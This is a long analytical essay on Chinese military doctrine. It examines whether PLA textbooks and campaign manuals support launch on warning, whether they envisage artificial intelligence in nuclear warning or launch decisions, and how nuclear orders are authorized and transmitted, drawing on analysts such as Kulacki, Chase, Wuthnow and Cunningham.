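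China would have to launch its missiles before the enemy warheads reach their targets, "effectively" explode and do any actual nuclear damage. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the United States to China, and one fired from a submarine nearby could take much less. In that time, China would have to detect and confirm the attack, get a decision from its top leaders, transmit the order and launch. The 2013 edition calls for the attack to be "definitely" established and the missiles launched "quickly", but more time spent confirming the attack leaves less time to launch.

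The passage calls such a launch a counterattack (*fanji*), so the writers consider it part of the "sole form" of nuclear use. In their second sentence, they justify it on the grounds that it accords with China's consistent policy of no first use and spares the nuclear force greater losses, which improves the force's ability to survive and retaliate. Launching preserves the ability to retaliate with the missiles, though not the missiles themselves.

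The passage, which Chase calls a new development, is new compared with the 2001 edition, but the Academy's 1987 edition already contained a similar idea. A general who had worked on the series told Kulacki that the first edition addressed concerns about the Soviet Union. The American programs of the 2000s may have made launch on warning more attractive to the writers, but the idea predates them.

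### A change of posture, or an opinion about policy?

In March 2015, Kulacki described the passage as a "shift to a launch-on-warning posture" and called it the most troubling of the PLA's responses to American threats. In a shorter piece that month, he wrote that China's military "may increase alert levels" and mentioned a Chinese decision to rely on early warning. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, under different commands, and he thought it unclear whether new warning systems would change that. If crews began keeping warheads on the missiles in peacetime, he thought this and launch-on-warning procedures would together greatly increase the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch.

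Chase saw no major change in nuclear policy or strategy in the same passage. He read it as a discussion of a posture China might adopt and a hint of debates that new capabilities would bring.

Kulacki came closer to this view in late 2017, when some of the writers explained to him that "can" referred only to what a no-first-use policy allows. He still considered his original report accurate because it said China could put its weapons on alert. But the explanation removes much of the support for the words "shift" and "decision".

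The text gives the writers' account some support. Right after describing the launch, they discuss whether it is consistent with no first use, as one would expect if "can" referred to permission. The opening requirement that conditions be in place also suggests that some were not in place in 2013.

Besides treating launch on warning as permissible, the 2013 edition argues that it would be useful because it would save the force from greater losses. On p. 148 it also calls for early warning and rapid response, both of which launch on warning requires. That call alone is weak evidence of support for launch on warning, since a force that waits to be hit before retaliating would also benefit from these capabilities. Warning would give its mobile launchers time to leave their bases. But the two pages together read like an argument to undecided leaders that launch on warning is lawful and worth having.

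Kulacki's 2017 findings on the alternatives make this more plausible. American officials had told Chinese strategists in person that the United States would not rule out a preemptive strike at the start of a war. Many strategists considered the risk of such a war low. The others saw two ways to protect the deterrent. China could build a much larger force, but its weapons experts said this would mean producing plutonium again and perhaps resuming nuclear tests, which would be expensive and diplomatically damaging. Or it could put the existing force on alert, which would require an early-warning system and possibly better missiles, since a Chinese engineer told Kulacki that the missiles of the time were not designed for continuous alert. Launch on warning could therefore appeal to people who wanted to keep the arsenal small.

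### Whether it would break the pledge

The 2013 edition says that launch on warning is compatible with no first use but does not argue for this in the passage. The reasoning probably depends on when a country counts as having "used" a nuclear weapon. The edition allows China to respond only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons against it (p. 172). If launching a nuclear missile counts as using it, an enemy that has launched one is already the first user, and China does not have to wait for the explosion.

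The old maxim *houfa zhiren* fits this interpretation better in Chinese than in English. In Chase's translation, China strikes only "after the enemy has struck", which suggests that something has already been hit. The Chinese literally means acting second and gaining control of the opponent, which leaves open whether the opponent's first strike has landed.

In interviews in 2014, some Chinese scholars told Chase that they opposed launch on warning because it was inconsistent with no first use and could be destabilizing. The most obvious reason for the first objection is that a warning could be false, in which case China's "counterattack" would be the first nuclear strike of the war. A country that waits for a nuclear explosion can still misjudge who was responsible, but it can hardly be mistaken about whether a nuclear attack has happened.

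The writers could answer that they require the attack to be definitely established, but that standard does not include a way to meet it. Kulacki lists false or ambiguous warnings, technical faults, damage to the warning system, and poor human judgment as risks. He and Chase note that the book discusses none of them. This is a serious gap, because the argument that launch on warning respects the pledge depends on the warning being accurate.

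Kulacki also suggests why the question matters more in Beijing than in Washington. Most American officials do not believe China's pledge, so they have little interest in what exactly would violate it. Chinese policymakers have to apply the pledge, and the answer is less obvious to them.

### Automation and artificial intelligence

The nuclear passages that Kulacki and Chase selected do not propose automating the tasks of confirming an attack and passing on an order within minutes, though a military might want to. None of the 21 excerpts contains the Chinese words for "intelligent", "unmanned" or "automated". "Decision-making" appears once, on p. 173, and refers to the opponent's decisions. Chase's articles do not mention any of these subjects or decision-support software either, although the second covers the missile force's modernization in some detail.

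Both analysts chose their passages to explain nuclear policy, and neither was looking for AI. Their silence on AI is good evidence that the main nuclear passages don't discuss it. It is weak evidence about the rest of the book, because a chapter on air power or command could discuss drones or automated systems without connecting them to nuclear weapons.

The selected passages come closest to discussing artificial intelligence on p. 148, which calls for raising the level of informatization in nuclear weapons systems. Some of the equipment this involves works automatically. A radar computer has to calculate a missile's path without human help, and a digital network forwards messages by itself. These functions do not need machine learning, and the passages do not call for it.

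The 2013 edition places the Second Artillery under the direct command of the Central Military Commission and the Party's top leaders, who must make all the key decisions about building and using the missile force (pp. 228, 234–235). It classifies every significant act of nuclear deterrence, and a nuclear counterattack of "any scale", as a major strategic action that only these leaders can order. A brigade commander therefore could not fire even one nuclear missile on his own authority, however certain the warning of an attack.

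This rule concerns leaders and commanders and does not mention machines, but a program that launched missiles by itself would violate it. These passages neither encourage nor forbid programs that compare radar tracks or list options for the leadership.

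## The 2020 edition on artificial intelligence and command

The National Defense University's 2020 textbook discusses artificial intelligence at some length, unlike the nuclear passages of the 2013 edition. Chapter 9, on military struggle in new domains, devotes its sixth section to AI (pp. 174–180), and the chapters on planning a war and building the armed forces return to it. The AI section never mentions nuclear weapons. On p. 388, however, the textbook calls for the Rocket Force to use "intelligent technology", right after a call for missile early warning. This is the passage that readers are most likely to mistake for a reference to AI in launch decisions.

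### Seven pages on AI

The section explains why AI matters to armed forces, describes how the major powers compete over it, and ends with five lines of guidance. Most of it concerns unmanned systems and development policy.

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. A person may steer it remotely, or it may follow a fixed route, so it need not contain much AI. Development policy covers how a country acquires a technology. AI in nuclear command would help people at a headquarters interpret a warning or choose a response, so it would belong to neither subject.

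The 2020 edition also describes military intelligentization as still in its infancy. Anyone who believed this had little reason to set rules allowing or forbidding AI in nuclear decisions.

The chapter on war planning describes AI's progress more favorably. According to Wuthnow's comparison of the 2017 and 2020 versions in China Brief, the University added a section in 2020 that describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization" (p. 185). The two statements are compatible, since a technology can develop quickly from a low starting point. But the section is about "informationized local wars", meaning informatized wars of limited area and aims, and it describes their "intelligentized features" as increasingly apparent. It presents AI as a growing part of informatized war, which has not yet given way to a new kind of war.

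In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) describes AI as having a much larger place in the 2020 edition. According to Mayer, the edition makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict" and presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions. Mayer cites no page for either claim, and supports the second with the work of Taylor Fravel, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, rather than with the textbook. Mayer also discusses artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks), but relies there on a Chinese article published in 2024, four years after the textbook.

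Chapter 13, on operational guidance, is further evidence against Mayer's interpretation. China bases its military strategic guidelines partly on a judgment about the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting to which the PLA must adapt. Wuthnow reports that, in the 2020 edition, this form is changing from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations" (pp. 264–267). The new form requires close coordination on land, at sea, in the air, in space, on computer networks, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the "cognitive domain" of human thought and perception. If the writers had believed that AI already dominated warfare, they would probably have included it in the name.

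Two passages on force building are also relevant. One calls for a networked command system (pp. 338–339), which would carry orders and data between headquarters and units. This is mainly a goal of informatization. Using AI in command would also require such a network, because a program can only analyze data that reaches it, but a military could build the whole network and still leave every judgment to its staff officers.

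The other passage calls for the fusion of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (p. 342). The 14th Five-Year Plan set the same goal, so this was leadership policy and not only an academic view. Fusing the three also means that the PLA did not intend to finish its networks before starting on AI. Neither passage assigns AI a task in nuclear command.

### What the University changed after 2017

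In their study note on the 2020 edition, Clay and Lee point out two changes in how the University writes about technology. The edition gives "informatization and intelligentization" as the conditions under which wars take place, and it drops a warning against technology traps hyped by strong powers.

The first change is good evidence that the University had adopted the leadership's vocabulary after Xi's speech of October 2017, but a passage that gave AI a specific task would be better evidence of new thinking. "Under conditions of informatization" had been a stock phrase in PLA writing for years, and adding a second noun to it is easy. The longer phrase can then appear in a discussion of almost anything, including missiles, without the writer having considered what AI would do there.

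The more interesting change is the deletion of a warning about technology traps, projects that a rich country promotes so that its rivals will waste money trying to keep up. Chinese commentators often cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s, which many of them believe helped to exhaust the Soviet economy. Such a warning encourages officers to ask whether the latest American enthusiasm is worth copying.

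The University may have dropped the warning because its writers had become more confident about new technologies, including AI, or because expressing doubt had become awkward after Xi told the armed forces to speed up intelligentization. The deletion is consistent with either explanation. The warning was about falling for a rival's propaganda, not about machines making mistakes, so its removal does not show that the University had stopped worrying about unreliable software.

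Intelligentization also became a requirement for particular parts of the armed forces. Besides the naval equipment, Wuthnow notes that the new chapter on joint logistics, which covers supply, medical services and transportation, calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities". The book names AI even in connection with such ordinary work, which makes its absence from other parts of the text more noticeable.

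### AI in commanders' decisions

If the University wanted to teach officers to consult AI before making a decision, it would probably do so in chapter 3 on strategic decisions, chapter 12 on war control or chapter 13 on operational guidance. Wuthnow found additions to chapters 3 and 13, but none that he describes involves AI.

In chapter 3, the 2017 version listed six criteria for formulating military strategic guidelines. The 2020 version adds the "strategic layout" of forces and resources (p. 61), for example the balance between the main theater of war and other regions. This addition concerns what leaders should consider and does not address the tools they should use. The main addition to chapter 13 is the multi-domain form of operations. The passage does not prescribe AI, although the PLA might want its help because coordinating forces in so many domains would give a headquarters far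 more information to handle. Wuthnow reports no major change to chapter 12.

Wuthnow's article is a short survey of what was new, so the 2020 edition may still contain a remark about computer support that the University carried over from 2017. But the revision probably did not introduce a major role for AI in high-level decisions, because Wuthnow was looking for material on intelligentization and reported the examples he found elsewhere.

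The revision pays more attention to the political reliability of people. A new section in chapter 10 describes wartime political work, the Communist Party's effort to organize and motivate the troops (pp. 212–216). The aims of this work include unifying the thinking of those who take part in a war, securing the Party's organizations and controlling military news. The revision claims that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to encourage defections have become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars, and closer Party supervision of soldiers is one of its responses to AI.

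This concern could eventually encourage or discourage the use of AI in command. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal people. The people who build and maintain such systems could still be bribed, however. Nouwens also lists political risk among the obstacles to these systems, along with bias, unreliability, and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people. A leadership worried about what its officers think also has reason to distrust software whose recommendations it cannot explain.

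According to Nouwens, PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as the next step after unmanned systems, but a distant one. They hope that better simulations will train troops who have never fought and supply data for a future "command brain". This order of development matches the emphasis on unmanned systems in the 2020 edition. It also suggests that AI would be especially hard to apply to nuclear command. No nuclear exchange has ever taken place, so a program meant to advise on one would have to be trained almost entirely on simulations, and its advice could be no better than the assumptions behind them.

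### The sentence on p. 388

In the chapter on the Rocket Force, the University asks the force to "actively use intelligent technology" to develop asymmetric counterweights. It calls for missile early warning in the preceding text, and it also wants the force to respond rapidly and stay on high alert. Someone who reads these demands together could easily imagine a computer that detects an attack and fires back.

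The Chinese term for "intelligent technology", *zhineng jishu*, shares its root with *zhinenghua*, so the sentence is about AI, although its position after early warning might suggest that it is about better spying.

"Asymmetric counterweight", usually *feiduichen zhiheng*, is a standard expression in PLA writing for offsetting a stronger opponent's advantage without copying it. For instance, China could respond to an American missile-defense system with missiles that are harder to intercept instead of building an equally large defense. *Zhiheng* means to check or counterbalance, but a translation engine can mistranslate it as "checks and balances".

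The sentence shows only that a textbook for senior officers tells the Rocket Force to use AI against the strengths of a more powerful opponent. Still, that instruction is more than a slogan, because it is more specific than a general call to intelligentize the armed forces.

The sentence does not specify what the AI would do. AI might guide a missile around defenses, control decoys, or help engineers design a better warhead casing, in which case the finished weapon need not contain any AI. The sentence may not be about nuclear weapons, since the force's conventional missiles would be useful asymmetric weapons against aircraft carriers and air bases.

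To get from this sentence to AI in launch decisions, a reader would have to add four claims:

1. The call for early warning and the call for intelligent technology belong to one program and are not just neighboring items in a list of needs.
2. The "counterweights" include the warning system itself, although the term normally describes a means of offsetting an opponent's strength.
3. AI in that system would do more than filter data or track objects. It would judge whether an attack was real or recommend a response.
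4. That judgment would lead to a launch without a decision by the leadership, or would at least carry great weight in one.

The first claim is possible, because a chapter on force development may well group related projects. The second is doubtful. The sentence does not support the third or the fourth, and the fourth conflicts with the Chinese government's continued statements that control of its nuclear weapons is centralized. The sentence is therefore not evidence of AI in launch decisions.

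If the request to the Rocket Force was already in the 2017 version, it predates Xi's call for intelligentization and may have been a general wish for advanced technology. If the University added it later, it may only reflect the instruction to mention intelligentization across the services. The second explanation is more likely because such requirements spread through the service chapters in 2020, but Wuthnow does not discuss this request. In either case, the request is for a capability and does not involve giving a machine authority.

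A force that wants early warning and a rapid response has little time to interpret sensor data, so it has an incentive to automate. This is a better argument for concern than one based on the wording of p. 388. The incentive is a reason to look for evidence of an automated system in other sources, but it is no substitute for a passage that describes one.

### Early warning without AI

Chapter 11 of the 2020 edition, on war operations, discusses warning in more detail. It opens with a new section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning (pp. 217–219). According to Wuthnow's summary, the section describes collecting intelligence from various platforms, processing it and distributing it to inform strategic decisions. It calls for near-real-time processing but does not mention AI.

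Near-real-time processing does not require modern AI. A warning center has to combine reports from several sensors, discard noise, work out where an object is going and send the result to the people who need it. American and Soviet computers did versions of this during the Cold War using rules written by programmers. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, could help recognize a launch in a satellite image or distinguish a warhead from a decoy. It could also make mistakes that are harder to predict, particularly when an attack does not resemble the examples.

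The section's demand for speed would have made sense in 1980, so it does not necessarily imply AI. The section also treats warning as information for a decision. A faster warning center would give leaders more time to think under existing procedures or let them launch earlier under new ones, and the demand for speed is compatible with both.

### What silence can show

The 2020 edition does not mention nuclear weapons when it discusses AI, or AI when it discusses early warning. This omission is evidence against a connection only to the extent that the edition would have been likely to mention one.

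Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst begins with a 20 percent estimate that the PLA had a plan in 2020 to use AI in nuclear command. If the writers would have had a 70 percent chance of mentioning such a plan if one existed, their silence is fairly strong evidence against it and should reduce the estimate to about 7 percent. If secrecy lowered that chance to 10 percent, their silence is almost worthless as evidence, and the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

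Secrecy, the most obvious explanation, accounts for missing details better than for a missing subject. The censors who endorsed the book would never have approved a description of the software in a warning center. But a foreign analyst would learn very little from a sentence recommending intelligent technology for processing warning data, and the censors allowed a similarly general sentence on p. 388. The Academy's reviewers had also allowed a discussion of launch on warning in 2013, which was at least as sensitive.

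Chinese civilians could also write about AI and nuclear deterrence. In late 2020, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University published a peer-reviewed article, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"). They describe current AI as essentially a tool for processing data according to definite rules. They argue that AI makes individual weapons more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, encourages decentralized networks of forces at the campaign and tactical levels, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

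Jia and Wang conclude that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers but does not affect strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence, and that it even helps to preserve a fragile balance between those powers. The subject was therefore not completely forbidden, although a reassuring conclusion by two civilians is easier to publish than a proposal by a general. The textbook's silence may also have an innocent explanation, since the article suggests that some Chinese specialists did not think AI mattered much to nuclear deterrence. Jia and Wang see war with AI as a new version of informatized war, as does the textbook (p. 185).

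The textbook genre explains part of the gap, since senior officers need principles more than software specifications. According to Wuthnow, most of the book's first part discusses strategy in the abstract, without reference to the PLA. Chapter 3 belongs to that part, so one would not expect it to describe the tools Chinese leaders use. The explanation is weaker for early warning, because the book covers intelligentized logistics and could have covered intelligentized radar as well.

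The way the University divided the work may explain some of the difference, since different people may have written about AI and about warning or missiles. The team that coordinated the chapters included the deputy director of the University's National Security College and two professors of military strategy, and Wuthnow thinks the book reads as a coherent whole. But editors who make chapters consistent may not notice a connection that none of the specialists has made.

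The edition's date of August 2020 is a good explanation for the absence of AI advisers from the chapters on decisions, since few officers anywhere were then thinking about a language model that could summarize intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. It is a poor explanation for the absence of AI from the section on reconnaissance, because image recognition with neural networks was already well established and militaries were openly interested in it.

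The University may have considered it settled that people make nuclear decisions, and so seen no need to add that a computer could not order a launch. Chinese military thought has long put people above weapons, partly under Marxist influence, and the 2013 edition reserves every nuclear launch for the top leadership. But textbooks exist partly to teach settled principles, and the 2020 edition has several pages on the Party's leadership of political work, which officers already knew about. It would probably have included a settled rule about AI too. The principle would also explain only the silence on launch decisions, not the silence on uses such as sorting radar data, which don't involve deciding whether to launch.

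The remaining explanation is that the PLA had no policy to report. It wanted AI, thought the technology was at an early stage and had not decided what AI should do in nuclear command. This explanation fits the seven pages on AI best, because those pages concentrate on acquiring the technology. It also fits Nouwens's finding that PLA researchers were still discussing the obstacles five years later. The absence of a policy is the most likely explanation for command decisions, but secrecy remains a serious possibility for early warning, because a military could have been testing AI on sensor data long before anyone wrote a policy.

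Better evidence could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and censorship | A restricted PLA text from before August 2020 that describes AI in warning or nuclear command | Restricted texts from the same years that also leave it out |
| Textbook genre | Staff manuals from the same period that name AI tools for these tasks | Manuals that are just as silent |
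| Date of writing | A later University edition that adds AI to the section on early warning | A later edition that discusses recent AI but leaves that section unchanged |
| Settled view that humans decide | An order or regulation from 2020 or earlier that reserves nuclear decisions for people | PLA officers debating the question as an open one |
| No policy | Internal requests for guidance, or rival proposals from different departments | A contract from before August 2020 for AI in a nuclear warning or command center |

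A new edition would be the easiest of these to obtain, but it would be ambiguous by itself. If the University added AI to the section on early warning, its writers might have learned about a new technology, or the censors might have let them mention an old program. A dated contract or technical paper could show which had happened. Nouwens also proposes watching civilian software. If Chinese companies or government offices came to rely on AI for complicated decisions, the PLA would probably be closer to using it in command. But civilian use would only indicate what the PLA could do, and a military has more reason to leave an available technology unused in nuclear command than anywhere else.

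## Campaign manuals on how a nuclear counterattack is commanded

The 2013 edition reserves nuclear use for China's top leaders, but it does not explain how an order gets from Beijing to a launch crew. Campaign manuals give more of this detail because they teach officers how to prepare and run an operation. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004) covers the missile force, and *The Science of Campaigns* (2006) covers the PLA as a whole. Both predate intelligentization, but the 2004 manual already describes an "automated" command system, so it shows which counterattack tasks the PLA had given to computers before it took up AI.

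### The two manuals

Kulacki's *The Science of Second Artillery Operations* (2014) describes the 2004 manual as a classified, 405-page training text. A committee of military educators wrote it under the supervision of the PLA's General Command. Kulacki prefers "operations" in the title because "campaigns" makes the book sound like a work of strategy. Despite its classification, several American university libraries hold copies, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* is a full English translation.

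Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, argues that the secret manual for the Second Artillery, the force that fires the missiles, gives only the force's own perspective. The Second Artillery carried out nuclear strategy but did not set it, so Wu does not consider the manual a better guide to Chinese policy than a white paper. In the 1980s, the force sent a book of nuclear strategy guidelines to its schools and training departments, and in 1989 the Central Military Commission formally criticized the force's leaders for doing so.

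*Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012) describes how the missile force set up a committee of retired senior officers in 1984, mainly to work out principles for its operations. Major General Li Lijing, who oversaw the work, soon found that China had no formal nuclear strategy to base them on. Some 50 to 60 experts from the PLA, the defense-industry commission and the Ministry of State Security met during 1987 to draft one, and the Central Military Commission endorsed it two years later. The force therefore had an approved strategy to work from when it wrote the 2004 manual, but the manual was still its own version of how to carry that strategy out.

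Wu also mentions an American analyst who suspected deception because the manual was so close to China's public policy. The manual's section on making nuclear threats during a conventional war is evidence against this, since anyone trying to reassure foreigners would have had good reason to leave it out.

*The Science of Campaigns* is more widely read. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA's Science of Campaigns*, faculty at the National Defense University wrote it, and almost all officers in the PLA's senior academies study it. In *China's Nuclear Forces*, Wortzel (2007) examines the book's nuclear doctrine through *A Guide to the Study of Campaign Theory*, an unclassified companion for students. The guide dates from 2001, so it corresponds to the 2000 edition, and the 2006 edition may differ.

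### Warning, alert and survival

China keeps its missile force at a low level of readiness in peacetime. In a 2019 profile for the Nautilus Institute, which cites the 2004 manual by page, Fiona Cunningham describes three levels of alert. At the lowest, used in peacetime, the missiles are with their units and the warheads are in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. At the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so.

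According to the 2001 guide (p. 389), China would raise the alert level of its land-based missiles on warning of an imminent missile attack, so that the force would survive. In a defense white paper quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, the force goes on alert even earlier, when China comes under a nuclear threat. The alert is then partly a signal to deter the enemy from attacking.

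A missile commander cannot raise the alert level without an order from the Central Military Commission and the Politburo, the Party's top political body. The depot can send out warheads only after that order. This gives the leaders a physical safeguard against an unauthorized launch, but it also means that the missiles would not have their warheads if an attack came without warning.

The backup headquarters have the same weakness. The force has basic, reserve and rear command posts and can add others, but the reserve and rear posts have staff only at the two higher alert levels. Missile units practice waiting out an attack by living in underground shelters on rationed food and water. Chinese media reports cited in the profile also describe units that postponed exercises until the weather was ideal or their best people were available.

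*Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania 2019) finds that Chinese strategists worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm. The low peacetime readiness of China's nuclear forces may help explain this. Because these forces need time to collect their warheads and staff their bunkers, a missed warning would hurt them badly, while a false alarm at this level of readiness would lead to an alert rather than a launch. The alert could still be dangerous if the enemy mistook it for preparations to strike first.

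The 2004 manual allows the force to attack only once an enemy has used nuclear weapons against China (p. 298). This most naturally means that nuclear weapons have already exploded in China. In 1974, the PLA began building a system to detect such explosions, and its glossary of military terms lists seismic waves, electromagnetic pulses and radiation among the signs to look for. The manual's sentence does not mention missiles still in flight, which the Academy's 2013 edition treats as sufficient grounds for a launch.

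### The order and its route

The same sentence requires combat orders from the "Supreme Command", the manual's term for the top wartime leadership. Cunningham thinks the decision to launch belongs to the Central Military Commission and the Politburo's Standing Committee, and finds no evidence that these leaders have authorized anyone else to launch if they are killed. Kania also thinks such delegation is unlikely, and expects that only Xi could authorize a nuclear attack.

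The Soviet Union also had to plan for the possibility that its leaders would die before giving the order. Kania describes its solution, Perimetr, as a system that combined delegated authority with some automation while keeping a person in the loop. The Nautilus Institute profile reports no Chinese equivalent.

Once the leaders have decided, the order passes down a chain of command. The chain established in 1967 ran from the Commission through the Second Artillery's headquarters and a missile base to a battalion, and by 2004 it also included the launch company (p. 161). If each level only passed orders to the next, the loss of one base could cut off orders to every unit under it. The manual therefore provides for "skip-echelon" command, in which headquarters can send an order directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a launch company (p. 336).

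The automated command system makes this possible by transmitting commands, combining intelligence and monitoring launches in real time (p. 168). A distant commander can watch a crew's preparations by video and consult maps and weather data. The technology was modest at first. During a test launch in October 1985, a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters relayed the commander's spoken instructions. The Second Artillery had extended the automated system to all its units by about 1998.

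None of this involves a computer deciding to launch. The Chinese term *zhihui zidonghua*, "command automation", means little more than computerized command and control, so "automated command" in a translation of the manual refers to something closer to an office network with a video link than to a doomsday machine. A 2012 encyclopedia of the missile force treats "command automation system" as another name for a system of command, control, communications and intelligence, and includes people among its parts.

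Of the command functions, combining intelligence leaves the most room for AI. The PLA could replace older software with machine learning for this task without changing who gives the order or how it is transmitted. The manual's rules on authority would still apply, but they would not protect leaders from a program that misrepresented the attack.

### Units cut off from headquarters

The 2004 manual describes several means of communication, including radio, cables and satellites. If all of a unit's links fail, liaison officers may deliver orders in person (p. 349). The unit then gets its order late, but Cunningham does not report that it may decide for itself. For a retaliatory strike on cities, a delay of some hours would matter less than an unauthorized launch.

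A liaison officer cannot drive to a submarine at sea, so Cunningham suggests that Chinese leaders may have to consider giving submarine crews launch authority in advance. That would be a real departure from the manual, which covers land-based missiles and so cannot show what leaders have decided about submarines.

A crew in a tunnel also has to know whether an order is genuine, including one that an officer brings to the entrance. The profile describes no procedure for checking. It says China probably has technical locks on its weapons, and that Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them in the 1990s. The United States gave no help with coded locks like its own, so China probably developed its own locks, perhaps with Russian assistance. Kania knows of no definitive evidence that China uses permissive action links, which block a weapon until someone enters the right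 code. The lack of information is unsurprising, because a military has good reason to keep its authentication procedures out of textbooks, even classified ones.

### Launch and further strikes

For years, the PLA could fire a mobile missile only from a site it had surveyed in advance, so a crew might have to reach such a site before carrying out the order. The 2004 manual assigns the force "important strategic targets" (p. 298). Kulacki stresses that the manual gives people in the field no discretion, and he connects this with the leaders' fear of losing control of their nuclear weapons.

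Wortzel lists the aims of a nuclear counterattack campaign in order of priority:

1. Make the will of the enemy and its population waver.
2. Destroy the enemy's command and control system.
3. Delay its military operations.
4. Reduce its capacity to raise forces and make war.
5. Weaken its ability to win a nuclear war.

These aims describe what a counterattack should achieve, not when it may begin. Wortzel considers them ambiguous enough to permit a preemptive strike, since such a strike could also weaken an enemy's will. The manual's sentence on p. 298 is better evidence on this question because it addresses timing directly.

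The second aim fits poorly with the hope expressed in the 2013 edition that a restrained counterattack would avoid a continuing exchange, because an enemy government that has lost contact with its forces may be unable to stop them. The difference could reflect a change in thinking after 2001, or the different concerns of campaign planners and strategists.

The sources say little about follow-on strikes. The white paper allows the missile force to counterattack alone or with the nuclear forces of other services. The manual requires an order from the Supreme Command for a nuclear attack, with no exception on p. 298 for a second salvo. Either the first order would have to cover later strikes, or the surviving leaders would have to issue another one through a damaged network.

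### Lowering the nuclear coercion threshold

Chapter 10 of the 2004 manual, on deterrence operations, ends with a section called "Lowering the Nuclear Coercion Threshold (Adjusting Nuclear Policy)" (pp. 294–296). It imagines a nuclear-armed enemy with far better conventional weapons attacking China's major strategic targets, while China has "no good strategy to resist the enemy". The Supreme Command could then order the missile force to make nuclear threats. In Kulacki's translation, the section lists four circumstances:

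1. Conventional attacks threaten nuclear power plants and could release radiation.
2. The enemy threatens conventional attacks on targets such as large hydroelectric plants, whose loss would endanger many people.
3. The enemy threatens heavy or medium-level conventional attacks on the capital, other cities, or political and economic centers.
4. A conventional war keeps escalating, China is in an extremely bad position, and the nation's survival is in danger.

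The list does not include conventional strikes on the nuclear missiles themselves, although the general phrase "major strategic targets" might cover them. Wortzel found that fear of such strikes had started a debate in China about no first use, and that some strategists wanted to answer a conventional strike of this kind with nuclear weapons.

The force would begin with warnings in the media, then display its preparations, and finally hold launch exercises. In the warnings, it would announce that China had adjusted its nuclear policy, and it might name the intended targets. Units must follow the Supreme Command's orders throughout and may not make important decisions "as they please".

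The threats alone would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because that promise covers only their use. China has separately promised not to threaten countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-weapon-free zones, but the enemy in this section has nuclear missiles. But the section also tells officers to make sure that the situation "after switching to nuclear attack" would favor China, which sounds like preparation for first use if the threats failed.

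Kulacki interprets the whole section as a plan for a bluff. The manual repeats the no-first-use rule only two pages later, and China then had a small arsenal that it kept off alert. The section also advises leaving "room to maneuver", which suggests to Kulacki a way to avoid carrying out the threat. The bluff could work because many Americans already doubt China's pledge and might fear that Chinese leaders would lose control of their weapons in a crisis.

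It could also provoke the enemy into striking first, and the section calls for the force to be ready to retaliate. Kulacki reports that, because of this danger and the other uncertainties, many Chinese experts believe the leadership would never choose the option, even though the missile force may be training for it. He does not name these experts, so readers cannot judge how much they know about the leaders' thinking.

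Wu sees even less conflict with no first use. He points out that the lowest threshold in the section is publicly declaring targets, and he quotes an earlier article by Kulacki, the Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks* (2011), which says that China would be showing its preparations to retaliate, not threatening to strike first. The full translation makes this hard to accept, because in all four of the section's circumstances the force is to threaten nuclear use to stop conventional attacks.

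Translation contributes to the dispute. Wu's English version of the heading refers to a "deterrence" threshold and Kulacki's to a "coercion" threshold, because *weishe* can be translated either way. According to the same 2011 article, American and Chinese experts spent 18 months on a joint nuclear glossary and agreed on about 1,000 terms, but not on "limited deterrence".

The threats are more likely a bluff, because the no-first-use rule follows so closely. But the section also calls for China's statements to be credible, and it contains no instruction to back down if the threats fail. It is evidence that the missile force had prepared an option for its leaders, but not that the leaders had accepted it. The 2013 edition's narrower view of deterrence may mean that the PLA had dropped the option, but that book came from another institution, so it is not proof.

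### What the manuals can no longer show

The manuals predate the PLA's major reforms of 2015–16, which replaced the military regions with theater commands. A nuclear order now probably passes through a joint operations command center under the Central Military Commission before it reaches the Rocket Force. Theater commands can control conventional missile units, but nuclear units still answer only to the Commission. As of 2019, Kania knew of no nuclear unit connected to the integrated command platform, the network the services share for joint operations.

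The rules on peacetime readiness are the most likely to be out of date. The National Defense University's 2015 strategy textbook, which Kania quotes, calls for strategic missile units to be "always maintaining a state of high alert". That is hard to reconcile with keeping their warheads in a distant mountain, unless "alert" referred only to the crews. The new silo fields also raise the question of whether warheads are still stored separately, because a missile in a silo cannot be hidden before its warhead arrives. The procedures for mobile launchers are therefore a poor guide to how China would operate silo-based missiles.

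No successor to either manual appears to be publicly available. The Commission's unpublished 2020 joint operations outline may have replaced parts of *The Science of Campaigns*, but foreign analysts do not know whether it covers nuclear forces. Nuclear units were outside the joint network in 2019, which suggests they have separate rules. But three services have nuclear weapons and would need to coordinate in any large counterattack, which is a reason to think the outline does cover them.

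Centralized authority is the safest inference, because the 2004 manual, the 2013 edition and the government's 2025 white paper all support it. The 2004 manual does not mention AI, but that omission is not evidence about the present. Its description of automation is more useful, as a baseline for later manuals. In 2004 the PLA described automated transmitting, combining and monitoring, so a later manual in which software recommended a response to an attack would go beyond that.

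## Party and government statements on military AI and nuclear decisions

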